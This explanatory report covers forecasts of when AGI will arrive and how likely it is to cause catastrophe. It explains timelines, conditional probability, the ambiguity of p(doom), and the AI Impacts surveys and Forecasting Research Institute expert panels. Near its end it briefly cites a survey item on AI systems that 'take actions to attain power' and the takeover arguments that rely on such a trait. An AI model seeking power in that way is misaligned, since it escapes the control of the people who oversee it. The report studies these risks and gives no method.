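# When AGI will arrive and how likely it is to end badly: estimates by alignment researchers and industry figures

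## What a forecast about AGI says: event, probability, date and condition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely refers to AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. People give numerical estimates of when it will arrive and how likely it is to lead to a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. They include alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), the heads of AI companies, machine-learning academics who fill in surveys, and forecasters with good records on other subjects.

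Forecasts about AGI usually reach the public as a single number, such as the year 2031 or a probability of 20%. To compare two forecasts, a reader needs to know what event each forecaster has in mind, how probable they think it is, by what date, and on what assumptions. A lot of apparent disagreement about AGI comes from a mismatch in one of these four. Two people can also give the same number while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

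### Probability as a degree of belief

A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% is stating how strongly they believe it will happen. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that the figure does not mean catastrophe has followed in 20% of comparable cases. A weather service that forecasts a 20% chance of rain can count how many of thousands of similar past days were wet, but nobody can make such a count for an AI catastrophe.

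Betting odds can express how strongly someone believes an event will happen. Someone who gives it a 20% chance should regard odds of four to one as fair, losing one dollar if the event does not happen and winning four if it does. A single outcome cannot show that the 20% was wrong, since events with a 20% chance happen regularly, but a long record can. If a forecaster gave a 20% chance to each of a hundred different events and sixty of them happened, the estimates were probably too low.

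This kind of check fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecast or collect on the bet. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) cites Philip Tetlock, a forecasting researcher, who asks pundits to tie a prediction to an objective measure, then set a deadline and wait. Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone will die. Forecasting smaller disasters as well, from a thousand deaths upwards, partly solves the problem, because people can observe those and may learn something from them about larger ones.

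### A timeline is a curve

Forecasters call a person's probabilities over possible arrival dates a timeline. The fullest way to write one down is as a cumulative curve, which gives the probability that AGI will have arrived by the end of each year. The curve never falls, because if AGI has arrived by the end of 2030, it has also arrived by the end of 2031. It need not reach 100%, since AGI may never arrive.

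Here is an invented timeline for someone speaking at the end of 2026.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
| 2029 | 12% | 38% |
| 2030 | 9% | 47% |
| 2031 | 7% | 54% |
| 2032–2035 | 14% | 68% |
| 2036–2040 | 10% | 78% |
| 2041–2050 | 10% | 88% |
| 2051–2070 | 7% | 95% |
| 2071–2100 | 5% | 100% |

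The *mode* is the single most likely year, here 2028. The *median* is the year by which the cumulative chance reaches 50%, here 2031. The *mean* is the average of the years, weighted by probability, here about 2037 (using the midpoint of each longer period). The *quartiles* are the years by which the cumulative chance reaches 25% and 75%. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, they are 2028 and 2039, so this person sees a 50% chance that AGI arrives between those dates.

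The three averages differ because the curve is right-skewed, since AGI could arrive very late but not in the past. The last two rows hold only 12% of the probability, but moving that 12% to 2031 would lower the mean to about 2032. The mode, by contrast, ignores the tail and reflects only the most likely year. This person considers that year to be 2028, but still sees a 74% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of it.

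In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The forecast is a probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policy maker who grasps this and concludes that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". Ord grants that this slightly understates what the forecast tells us, but he considers it a much better summary than "4 years", which nearly everyone would take to mean three to five.

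When someone says "I have a two-year timeline", they probably mean the median, according to *what do you mean by a two year agi timeline*, a short note from April 2026 whose author had at first assumed the mean. The mean is undefined if a forecaster gives any probability to AGI never arriving. Suppose the last 5% in the table belongs to "never". The mode is still 2028 and the median still 2031, but there is no average date, because "never" has no date to include. The forecaster could give a mean for only the futures in which AGI does arrive (between 2034 and 2035 here), but they should say so.

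Comparisons between forecasts should use the same summary statistic for both. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers compared an old mode with a new median and so overstated how much the forecasters had changed their minds. A single forecast can also support statements that sound opposed. The table supports both "there is better than a one-in-three chance of AGI by the end of 2029" and "AGI will probably take longer than that". Ord suspects that a substantial part of the public disagreement over short and long timelines is of this kind.

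### One person's uncertainty and a group's disagreement

A headline about what "experts expect" is usually based on a group median. If five forecasters have individual medians of 2029, 2032, 2040, 2055 and 2090, the group median is the middle one, 2040.

The range from 2029 to 2090 shows how much the five disagree, but not how unsure each of them is. Their medians would be the same whether each was almost certain of their own year or spread their probability over a century. If all five named 2040, there would be no spread between their medians, yet each might still put a quarter of the probability before 2030 and another quarter after 2060. A narrow range of expert medians therefore does not show that the experts are confident about the date.

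*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) separates each respondent's uncertainty from the disagreement between respondents in a large survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that full automation of human work would be feasible by 2048. Most of the field did not share that view, since a quarter of respondents put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

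The result also depends on how an analyst combines the answers. If three people give 1%, 10% and 70% for the same year, their median is 10% and their mean is 27%. Neither is obviously right. Adamczewski used the median where earlier analysts of the same survey had used the mean, and reported very low confidence that this was an improvement.

### Conditional probability

Many statements about AI risk are conditional. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) uses American politics to illustrate the difference between ordinary and conditional forecasting questions. An ordinary question is whether the Democrats will win the next election. A conditional one is how a Democratic win would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

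The conditional probability of a catastrophe C given AGI, written P(C | A), is the share of the AGI futures in which the catastrophe also occurs:

$$P(C \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } C)}{P(A)}$$

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the form that is more useful here:

$$P(A \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(C \mid A)$$

Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 and, if it is built by then, a 25% chance that it causes a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe from AGI built by 2040 is then 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15, or 15%. That leaves a 45% chance of AGI by 2040 that causes no catastrophe, and a 40% chance of no AGI by 2040.

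Those forty futures are not all safe. AGI may arrive in 2045 in some of them and go badly, and AI that falls short of AGI could do great harm in any of the hundred. The 15% covers only catastrophes caused by AGI built by 2040, though the catastrophes themselves might come later.

A second forecaster can reach the same 15% with opposite beliefs, giving AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040 and catastrophe a 75% chance if it does. The first forecaster expects AGI fairly soon and thinks people will probably handle it, while the second doubts that it is close but thinks it would most likely be catastrophic. A breakthrough in AI capabilities next year would alarm the second far more than the first, which a reader couldn't predict from the 15% alone.

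### Reading "my P(doom) is 20%"

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The term uses the mathematical notation for the probability of an event but doesn't define the event precisely. "My P(doom) is 20%" therefore gives a probability but leaves out the exact event, the date and the condition, which a usable estimate also needs.

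**The event.** Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, takes doom to mean the extermination of all humankind. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, find that people who use the term generally also count the collapse of civilization and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses control of its future whether or not people survive. Someone who expects AI to seize control and keep humans alive could therefore report a P(doom) near zero or near 100%, depending on the definition. Even for the more formal term “existential catastrophe”, the literature has no uniform account of which events count, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

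Even careful reports sometimes put forecasts of different events side by side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, alongside experts' estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 for an "AI-related catastrophe". Extinction is only one kind of catastrophe, so anyone who gives extinction a 25% chance must give catastrophe at least that much, and the mismatch makes the disagreement look smaller than it is.

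**The probability.** The test sentence includes a number, which makes it more informative than "AI poses a serious risk", a claim that people with estimates of 2% and 60% could both accept. But forecasters often hold two numbers. One follows from their own arguments taken at face value. The other is their all-things-considered forecast, which allows for what their model leaves out and for disagreement from informed people. Someone whose own reasoning leads to 80% may forecast 20% out of humility, so a listener will want to know which number they are hearing.

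The **date** a forecast runs to can greatly change its probability. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), lists several meanings of the term, ranging from death by AI within five to ten years to death by AI within 80 to 200 years. Marcus, in *p(doom)*, takes it to mean extinction in roughly the next hundred years. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert, assuming slow AI progress, put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. The second figure is 25 times the first, although the panel, event and condition are the same.

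The date in a forecast can also change when others repeat it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that there was a chance above 10% that AI kills all humans "within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes him correctly but a few lines later restates the forecast as a chance of more than 10% "by 2030". A headline in The Irish Times, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), also used 2030. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years from September 2026, a little over 4% would fall before the end of 2030, so the changed date more than doubles the stated risk for that period.

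P(doom) figures assume different **conditions**. Some people mean the chance of doom given AGI, or given superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks). Others mean the overall chance of doom, which also accounts for the chance that AGI never arrives. Estimates can also depend on the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts raised theirs for 2030 from 0.08% to 1% when told to assume rapid progress. A reader who replied to King raised another condition, the human response. P(doom) might be much lower under an effective global regulatory regime than if nobody does anything, and most people who quote a figure don't say which they assume.

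One person with settled beliefs can give quite different answers depending on the question. The earlier forecaster, who gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, might also give a 90% chance by 2100. They might put the chance of catastrophe given AGI at 25%, whenever AGI comes, and expect half of the catastrophes to be extinctions.

| What the forecaster takes "doom" to mean | Calculation | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
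| Extinction from AGI built by 2040 | 0.60 × 0.25 × 0.50 | 7.5% |
| Any catastrophe from AGI built by 2040 | 0.60 × 0.25 | 15% |
| Any catastrophe from AGI built by 2100 | 0.90 × 0.25 | 22.5% |
| Any catastrophe, given that AGI is built | 0.25 | 25% |

A usable version of the test sentence might be: "I think there is a 20% chance that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity by 2100, whether or not AGI is built, if governments keep regulating AI about as they do now." This is clumsy, which helps explain why people use the short version. King would retire the term "p(doom)", while *In partial defence of p(doom)* defends it as a quick way to tell someone who puts the chance of doom at 1% from someone who puts it at 80%.

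### Why AGI has many definitions

A timeline such as "AGI by 2031" also needs a test for what counts as AGI, and whoever writes the test has to make several choices that can each shift the date by years.

Forecasters defining AGI must decide whether to include physical work. An AI that can do every desk job but cannot lay bricks would meet a definition based on cognitive tasks but not one based on all occupations. Forecasters must also decide whether AI has to do all tasks or only most of them. Some ask when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and the remaining 1% may be the hardest to automate. They must also specify whether AI has to be in use or only capable of the work, since a machine that could do a nurse's job may exist long before hospitals use it. Finally, they must decide whether cost matters, because a system that equals a good lawyer at ten times the fee matches human ability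 but is little use as a replacement.

Small differences in wording can also shift forecasts by decades. In the survey that Adamczewski analysed, the research group AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could outperform people at every *task* and others when they could do so in every *occupation*. The two median dates were more than sixty years apart.

Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can see it clearly and plan for it, but the haze thickens so gradually around them that they cannot say when they entered it. Ord thinks the haze has already begun. In February 2026, an article in *Nature* argued that the best current systems should count as AGI. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher but accepts that the matter is debatable. Someone persuaded by the article and someone who thinks AGI must include a robot that can lay bricks could agree on every fact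 about today's AI and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart.

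## Surveys of machine-learning researchers

Before AI Impacts ran its surveys, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom asked experts how likely "high-level machine intelligence" was to arrive by various dates. They reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom published a short version in 2014, so the answers date from a time when AI could do very little of what it does now.

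AI Impacts has since run a larger poll, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who heads the group, has led all four rounds. The two most quoted results are from the 2023 round, which gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047 and a 5% chance that AI leads to something like human extinction. Both figures depend heavily on how AI Impacts phrased the questions.

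### Who gets the survey and who answers it

AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and received 352 responses in 2016 and 738 in 2022. For 2023 it widened the pool to six venues, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team collected about 21,800 names and found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. The team offered each person $50, because a pilot had shown that payment brought in many more responses, and 2,778 people (15%) replied.

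Anyone with a recent paper on any topic at one of these venues qualified, so the sample consists of working researchers in general, most of whom do not study AGI or forecasting. Half the respondents had worked in their area of AI for five years or less.

AI Impacts gave many questions to random subsets of respondents, so nobody saw all of them. This kept the survey short and tested whether wording matters. Two randomly chosen groups should hold much the same views on average, so if they get different versions of a question, a large gap between their answers must come mostly from the wording.

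### From three answers to one curve

For each milestone a respondent gives three pairs of a date and a probability. Someone might see a 10% chance within 4 years, a 50% chance within 15 and a 90% chance within 40. To get a full timeline from the three points, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, which belongs to a family of right-skewed curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%:

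$$F_i(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k_i)} \int_0^{t/\theta_i} u^{\,k_i-1} e^{-u}\, du$$

Here F is respondent i's probability that the milestone arrives within t years. The number k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes it level off at 100%. The answers above fit a curve with k of about 1.5 and θ of about 12.7 years, which also gives probabilities the respondent never stated, such as a 71% chance within 24 years.

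The aggregate forecast is the average of everyone's curves:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Suppose two other people give the milestone a 45% and a 34% chance of arriving within 24 years. Together with the 71%, these average to 50%, so the headline date would be 24 years away, even though two of the three people think the milestone will probably take longer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls the 2047 date a median estimate, but it comes from averaging curves this way. Adamczewski's reanalysis took the median of the curves instead, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced open-source code that lets anyone try other choices.

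The method cannot represent an answer of "never", because a gamma curve always approaches 100%. When respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", the analysts entered 100 million years. In 2023, 196 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible, and the analysts dropped those answers.

Individual forecasts varied widely, but respondents did not seem to realise it. When AI Impacts asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when human-level AI would arrive, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

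### Tasks and occupations

The survey defines two milestones for human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, exists once machines working without human help can do every task better than people and at a lower cost. *Full automation of labor* exists when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do the whole job better and more cheaply than human workers. Under both definitions, respondents should ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a task or job counts once machines could do it.

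In 2023, the 1,714 respondents asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave, in aggregate, a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 774 asked about full automation gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

The respondents' 69-year gap between HLMI (2047) and full automation (2116) is hard to defend. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of a surgeon's tasks, and everyone else's too. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, and perhaps a little sooner, because some tasks belong to no job. AI Impacts also found a gap of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so the 2023 result was not a one-off.

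Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the 69-year gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts, but they list several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so those asked about full automation may have allowed for wars or bans. That would make their forecasts later, but it could account for 69 years only if they thought disruption was very likely or would last very long.

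Some respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations and desk work when they thought about tasks. In the same block of questions, respondents named a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Computing and mathematics drew the most answers (91), followed by the sciences (77) and health care (56). This is some evidence against that explanation, since one would expect more manual jobs and fewer computing jobs if physical work were the main reason for the late date.

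The order of the questions is a more persuasive explanation. Before being asked about full automation, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be especially hard to automate. Someone who has just considered what makes surgery difficult will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. Some respondents may also have forecast when employers would automate the work rather than when they could, despite the instruction. Grace and colleagues saw signs of such differences in interpretation when they tested the questions.

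No one has shown which of the two dates is more accurate, but the HLMI date, 2047, gets nearly all the attention. Quoting it alone omits the researchers' later date for full automation, 2116. AI Impacts acknowledged this problem in its first account of the 2022 results, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), which says the headline figure is biased because it leaves out the answers on full automation.

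### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also varied how it asked for dates. Half the respondents estimated the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person used the same format throughout. For most other milestones, the longest period was 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey, and AI Impacts kept it so that the results would stay comparable.

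People who supplied years reached even odds of HLMI in 17 years, which is 2040, while people who supplied probabilities reached them in 34, which is 2057. AI Impacts saw the same pattern in its earlier surveys. If respondents had settled timelines, the two formats would give the same result, since someone who sees even odds in 20 years would answer "20 years" to one version and "50%" to the other.

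Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. That is reasonable without further evidence, but it makes 2047 a compromise between two groups who gave quite different answers. A survey that used only one format would have reported a date seven or ten years away from 2047, depending on the format. The difference suggests that many respondents first came up with a timeline while answering the survey.

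### How the dates have moved

AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly identical, so changes between its surveys are easier to trust than any single predicted date. If the wording of a question makes answers ten years too late, it should do so in every survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
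| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than one year. The date for full automation of labor moved even further, from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) ran from June to August of that year, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the autumn of 2023, researchers had also seen GPT-4. The wider pool of respondents in 2023 does not explain the change, since researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML gave much the same answers as everyone else. The choice of question format does not explain it either, because even the later of the two 2023 dates, 2057, was earlier than the combined date of 2060 from the year before.

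The researchers came to expect human-level AI much sooner, but their forecasts for particular abilities changed much less. In both years the survey covered 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song that listeners would mistake for a hit artist's. The expected dates for these moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the 32 they moved later. Perhaps ChatGPT changed the researchers' general sense of what was possible more than their view of any one task.

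AI Impacts ran the survey again in late 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", indicates that expected dates moved earlier again. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the respondents' median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, less than two years after they answered. The 2023 respondents had given a similar date, 27 years away. The 2024 answers were almost two years old when they were published, so they don't reflect the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

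In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which runs the AAAI conference, reported that 76% of 475 researchers surveyed thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. Scaling means making AI systems larger and training them with more data and computing power. This finding does not necessarily contradict these shorter timelines, because it concerns how AGI might be reached, not when. A researcher could be among the 76% and still expect AGI by 2035 if they think someone will find the missing ideas by then. It is also unclear how new a method must be to no longer count as a current approach.

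### Four questions about extinction

AI Impacts asks about catastrophe in four ways, and each respondent in 2023 got two of them. Everyone got a question about the overall impact of HLMI, which asked them to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity "in the long run", from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Near the end, each person also got one of three randomly chosen questions about the probability they put on "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differ in the cause and the period.

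| Cause in the question | Assumption | Period | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (overall impact) | HLMI will exist | "in the long run" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| "future AI advances" | none | no limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | no limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | none | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

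Only the question on overall impact is conditional, and only the version in the last row has a deadline. For the others, an extinction in the year 2500 would count.

Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, but two of the medians conflict. Respondents gave a median probability of 10% to extinction through loss of control of AI, and 5% to extinction through AI advances of any kind. The first cannot be more probable than the second, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. People might also use AI to build a weapon that kills everyone, for example. The means differ in the same direction, and both patterns appeared in 2022 too. Respondents were assigned one question or the other at random, so the wording must be responsible. Describing how a disaster would happen probably makes it easier to imagine, and so makes it seem more likely.

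The mean for the overall-impact question, 9%, is also well below the others, even though that question assumes HLMI and its worst category is broader than extinction. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered the figure for the worst one. When asked only about extinction, people can give a number without weighing other outcomes.

The share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% ranges from 38% on the overall-impact question to 51% on the one about loss of control. People usually quote this range, and much of its width comes from differences in how the questions were worded. One in ten respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 25% or more.

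On the question about AI's overall impact, 68% of respondents nevertheless thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to extremely good ones. A typical respondent's forecast was therefore mostly hopeful, with a smaller probability of extinction. Still, 70% thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it does.

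Researchers' estimates of the risk have hardly risen as their forecast dates for HLMI have moved closer. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, gives a median probability of 5% for extremely bad outcomes, the same as in 2022 and 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for HLMI moved thirteen years closer, but the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave them at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to the two extinction questions that AI Impacts asked in both years hardly changed. One might expect the estimates to rise if researchers thought a shorter wait left less time to make AI safe. As a group they don't seem to think so, or else something reassured them at the same time.

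Other answers may partly explain why most respondents are not more worried. The median respondent saw only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a slower transition would leave time to notice problems. AI Impacts also listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. The median respondent gave less than even odds to only one of them, that such systems would "take actions to attain power", which is a trait many arguments for an AI takeover rely on.

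### Headlines, silent researchers and quick guesses

News outlets reported the 5% median in January 2024. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens with the claim that leading AI scientists see a 5% chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* opens with similar headlines, and its title attributes the exaggeration to the survey.

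The headlines are wrong in several ways. A median of 5% means that about half the respondents gave that figure or less, so the researchers as a body do not hold that view. On the overall-impact question, 42% of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%. Gizmodo's mention of AI becoming uncontrollable matches the one question whose median was 10%. No question was about extinction alone. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, that the share may be low, and that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. This is a fair criticism of the coverage and of a question that combines two outcomes many people would rate very differently.

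A more damaging criticism is that the survey attracts people who already worry about AI. Soon after the results came out, a reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that many AI researchers are unconcerned about the risks, so they may not have opened a survey on the subject, and that they would have answered differently. Because 85% of the invited researchers did not respond, even a modest bias could affect the results.

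Grace first replies that most people could not have known what they were declining, because the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and human extinction first comes up on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If talk of extinction put people off, more of them should have left when they came to it.

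Grace's best evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had previously thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who work mainly on AI safety should all have picked the top answer, that it was a particular interest of theirs, but only 10% of the sample did. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on the survey because of a danger they had hardly thought about.

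Some researchers decline to take part on principle. Grace estimates from a tiny informal poll that they could make up roughly a tenth of those who did not respond, or about 1,570 people, which is 8.5% of everyone with a working address. If all of them would have answered below 5%, and the other nonrespondents resemble those who replied, the median for the whole pool would be the respondents' current 45th percentile. According to AI Impacts, that is also 5%, because so many people chose that number.

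A boycott of that size would therefore not change the headline figure. The weak point is the assumption about the other non-respondents, which nobody can check without getting more of them to answer. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the results change. At least one known difference between groups may have led the survey to understate risk. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did expected HLMI sooner and gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises a different concern about dates, that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

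Grace's defence against the charge of self-selection invites another objection. If the 5% figure holds up without the people who care most about AI risk, it must rest largely on people who have barely considered it, and a critic can fairly question how informative their answers are. Grace points out that respondents who have thought "a lot" or "a great deal" give similar or somewhat higher numbers, so more reflection does not seem to remove the concern. This is only partly reassuring, because people who find the danger implausible are also less likely to keep thinking about it.

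A related suspicion, which has some experimental support, is that people who write "5%" mean "very unlikely", perhaps one in a million. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that this undermines the survey, because someone who thinks the risk is tiny and wants a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1. Many respondents also chose 10% or far more, and it would be strange if people who answered 5% meant one in a million while those who answered 20% or 50% meant what they wrote. Grace adds that, as far as AI Impacts knows, researchers have seen the effect only once. Still, such a large effect is a reason not to read much into the difference between 5% and 10%.

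There is little dispute that the framing of questions affects the answers. Grace lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions first among the survey's serious limitations, and Grace and colleagues make the same point in their paper and add that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. Averaging a large group's answers can partly cancel out individual errors, but not if the wording pushes everyone's answers in the same direction, as it evidently did with tasks and occupations.

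Grace argues that the survey is still worth running because governments have to bet on some view of the future. Grace adds that people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about an existential catastrophe, a claim the survey can refute even if its exact numbers are poor. On each of the four questions, more than a third of the researchers who answered put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at 10% or higher.

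## Expert panels, superforecasters and forecasting platforms

AI Impacts pays all respondents the same amount, so they have no financial incentive to think harder. It also draws a fresh sample for each survey, which makes it difficult to see whether individuals change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve people's forecasts, designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to avoid both problems. Since June 2025, the institute has put regular rounds of questions to the same people. It ties their rewards to accuracy, which works well for questions about next year but much less well for questions about 2060.

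### The members of the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The organizers wanted the people governments would be most likely to consult, so they invited heavily cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, contributors to leading AI models and think tank staff. Twelve of the experts have appeared on *TIME*'s lists of the most influential people in AI.

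Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament covered short-term geopolitical questions, so their results are weak evidence of how well they can forecast a technology decades ahead.

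Of the 4,013 experts on the institute's own lists, 280 (7%) took part, about half the response rate of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues corrected for these differences by giving more weight to under-represented groups, and the results barely changed. However, weighting cannot correct for differences within a group. If the economists who accepted take AI more seriously than those who declined, the weighted results will still over-represent their views.

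Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between the forecasts of the four professions, which included company employees and economists. Most of the disagreement was within each profession. On questions where experts could give a range, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%.

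### AGI in Wave 8

Wave 8 of the panel's survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". It must do so on "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks" in each job, and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

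This definition excludes physical work, and it allows AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks in a job and to cost more than a person. But AI must meet the standard in every desk job, so a system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but was mediocre at one other desk job would not qualify. Neither would a system that a company kept for its own use. The standard is human performance in 2025, so it does not rise if workers improve with the help of AI.

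A footnote to the same announcement sets a different test, beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The two tests differ as beating a strong club chess player differs from beating the world champion. The footnote is probably just loosely worded, but anyone who reads only the footnote will picture a considerably more capable machine.

Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They also forecast the year this will happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement and, assuming it happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance of agreement, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

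It is hard to tell from these dates whether LEAP's experts or AI Impacts' respondents are more cautious. LEAP's 2050 seems surprisingly late because AI Impacts' respondents, answering two and a half years earlier, gave 2047 for HLMI, which also covers physical tasks and has to be cheaper than people. But the same AI Impacts survey produced 2116 when the question was about occupations, and LEAP's definition is also based on occupations.

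LEAP's experts do expect substantial progress before 2050. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how many hours they would take a human expert. The median expert expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The experts therefore expect about twenty years between an AI that can reliably do a day's programming and one that beats most professionals in every desk job.

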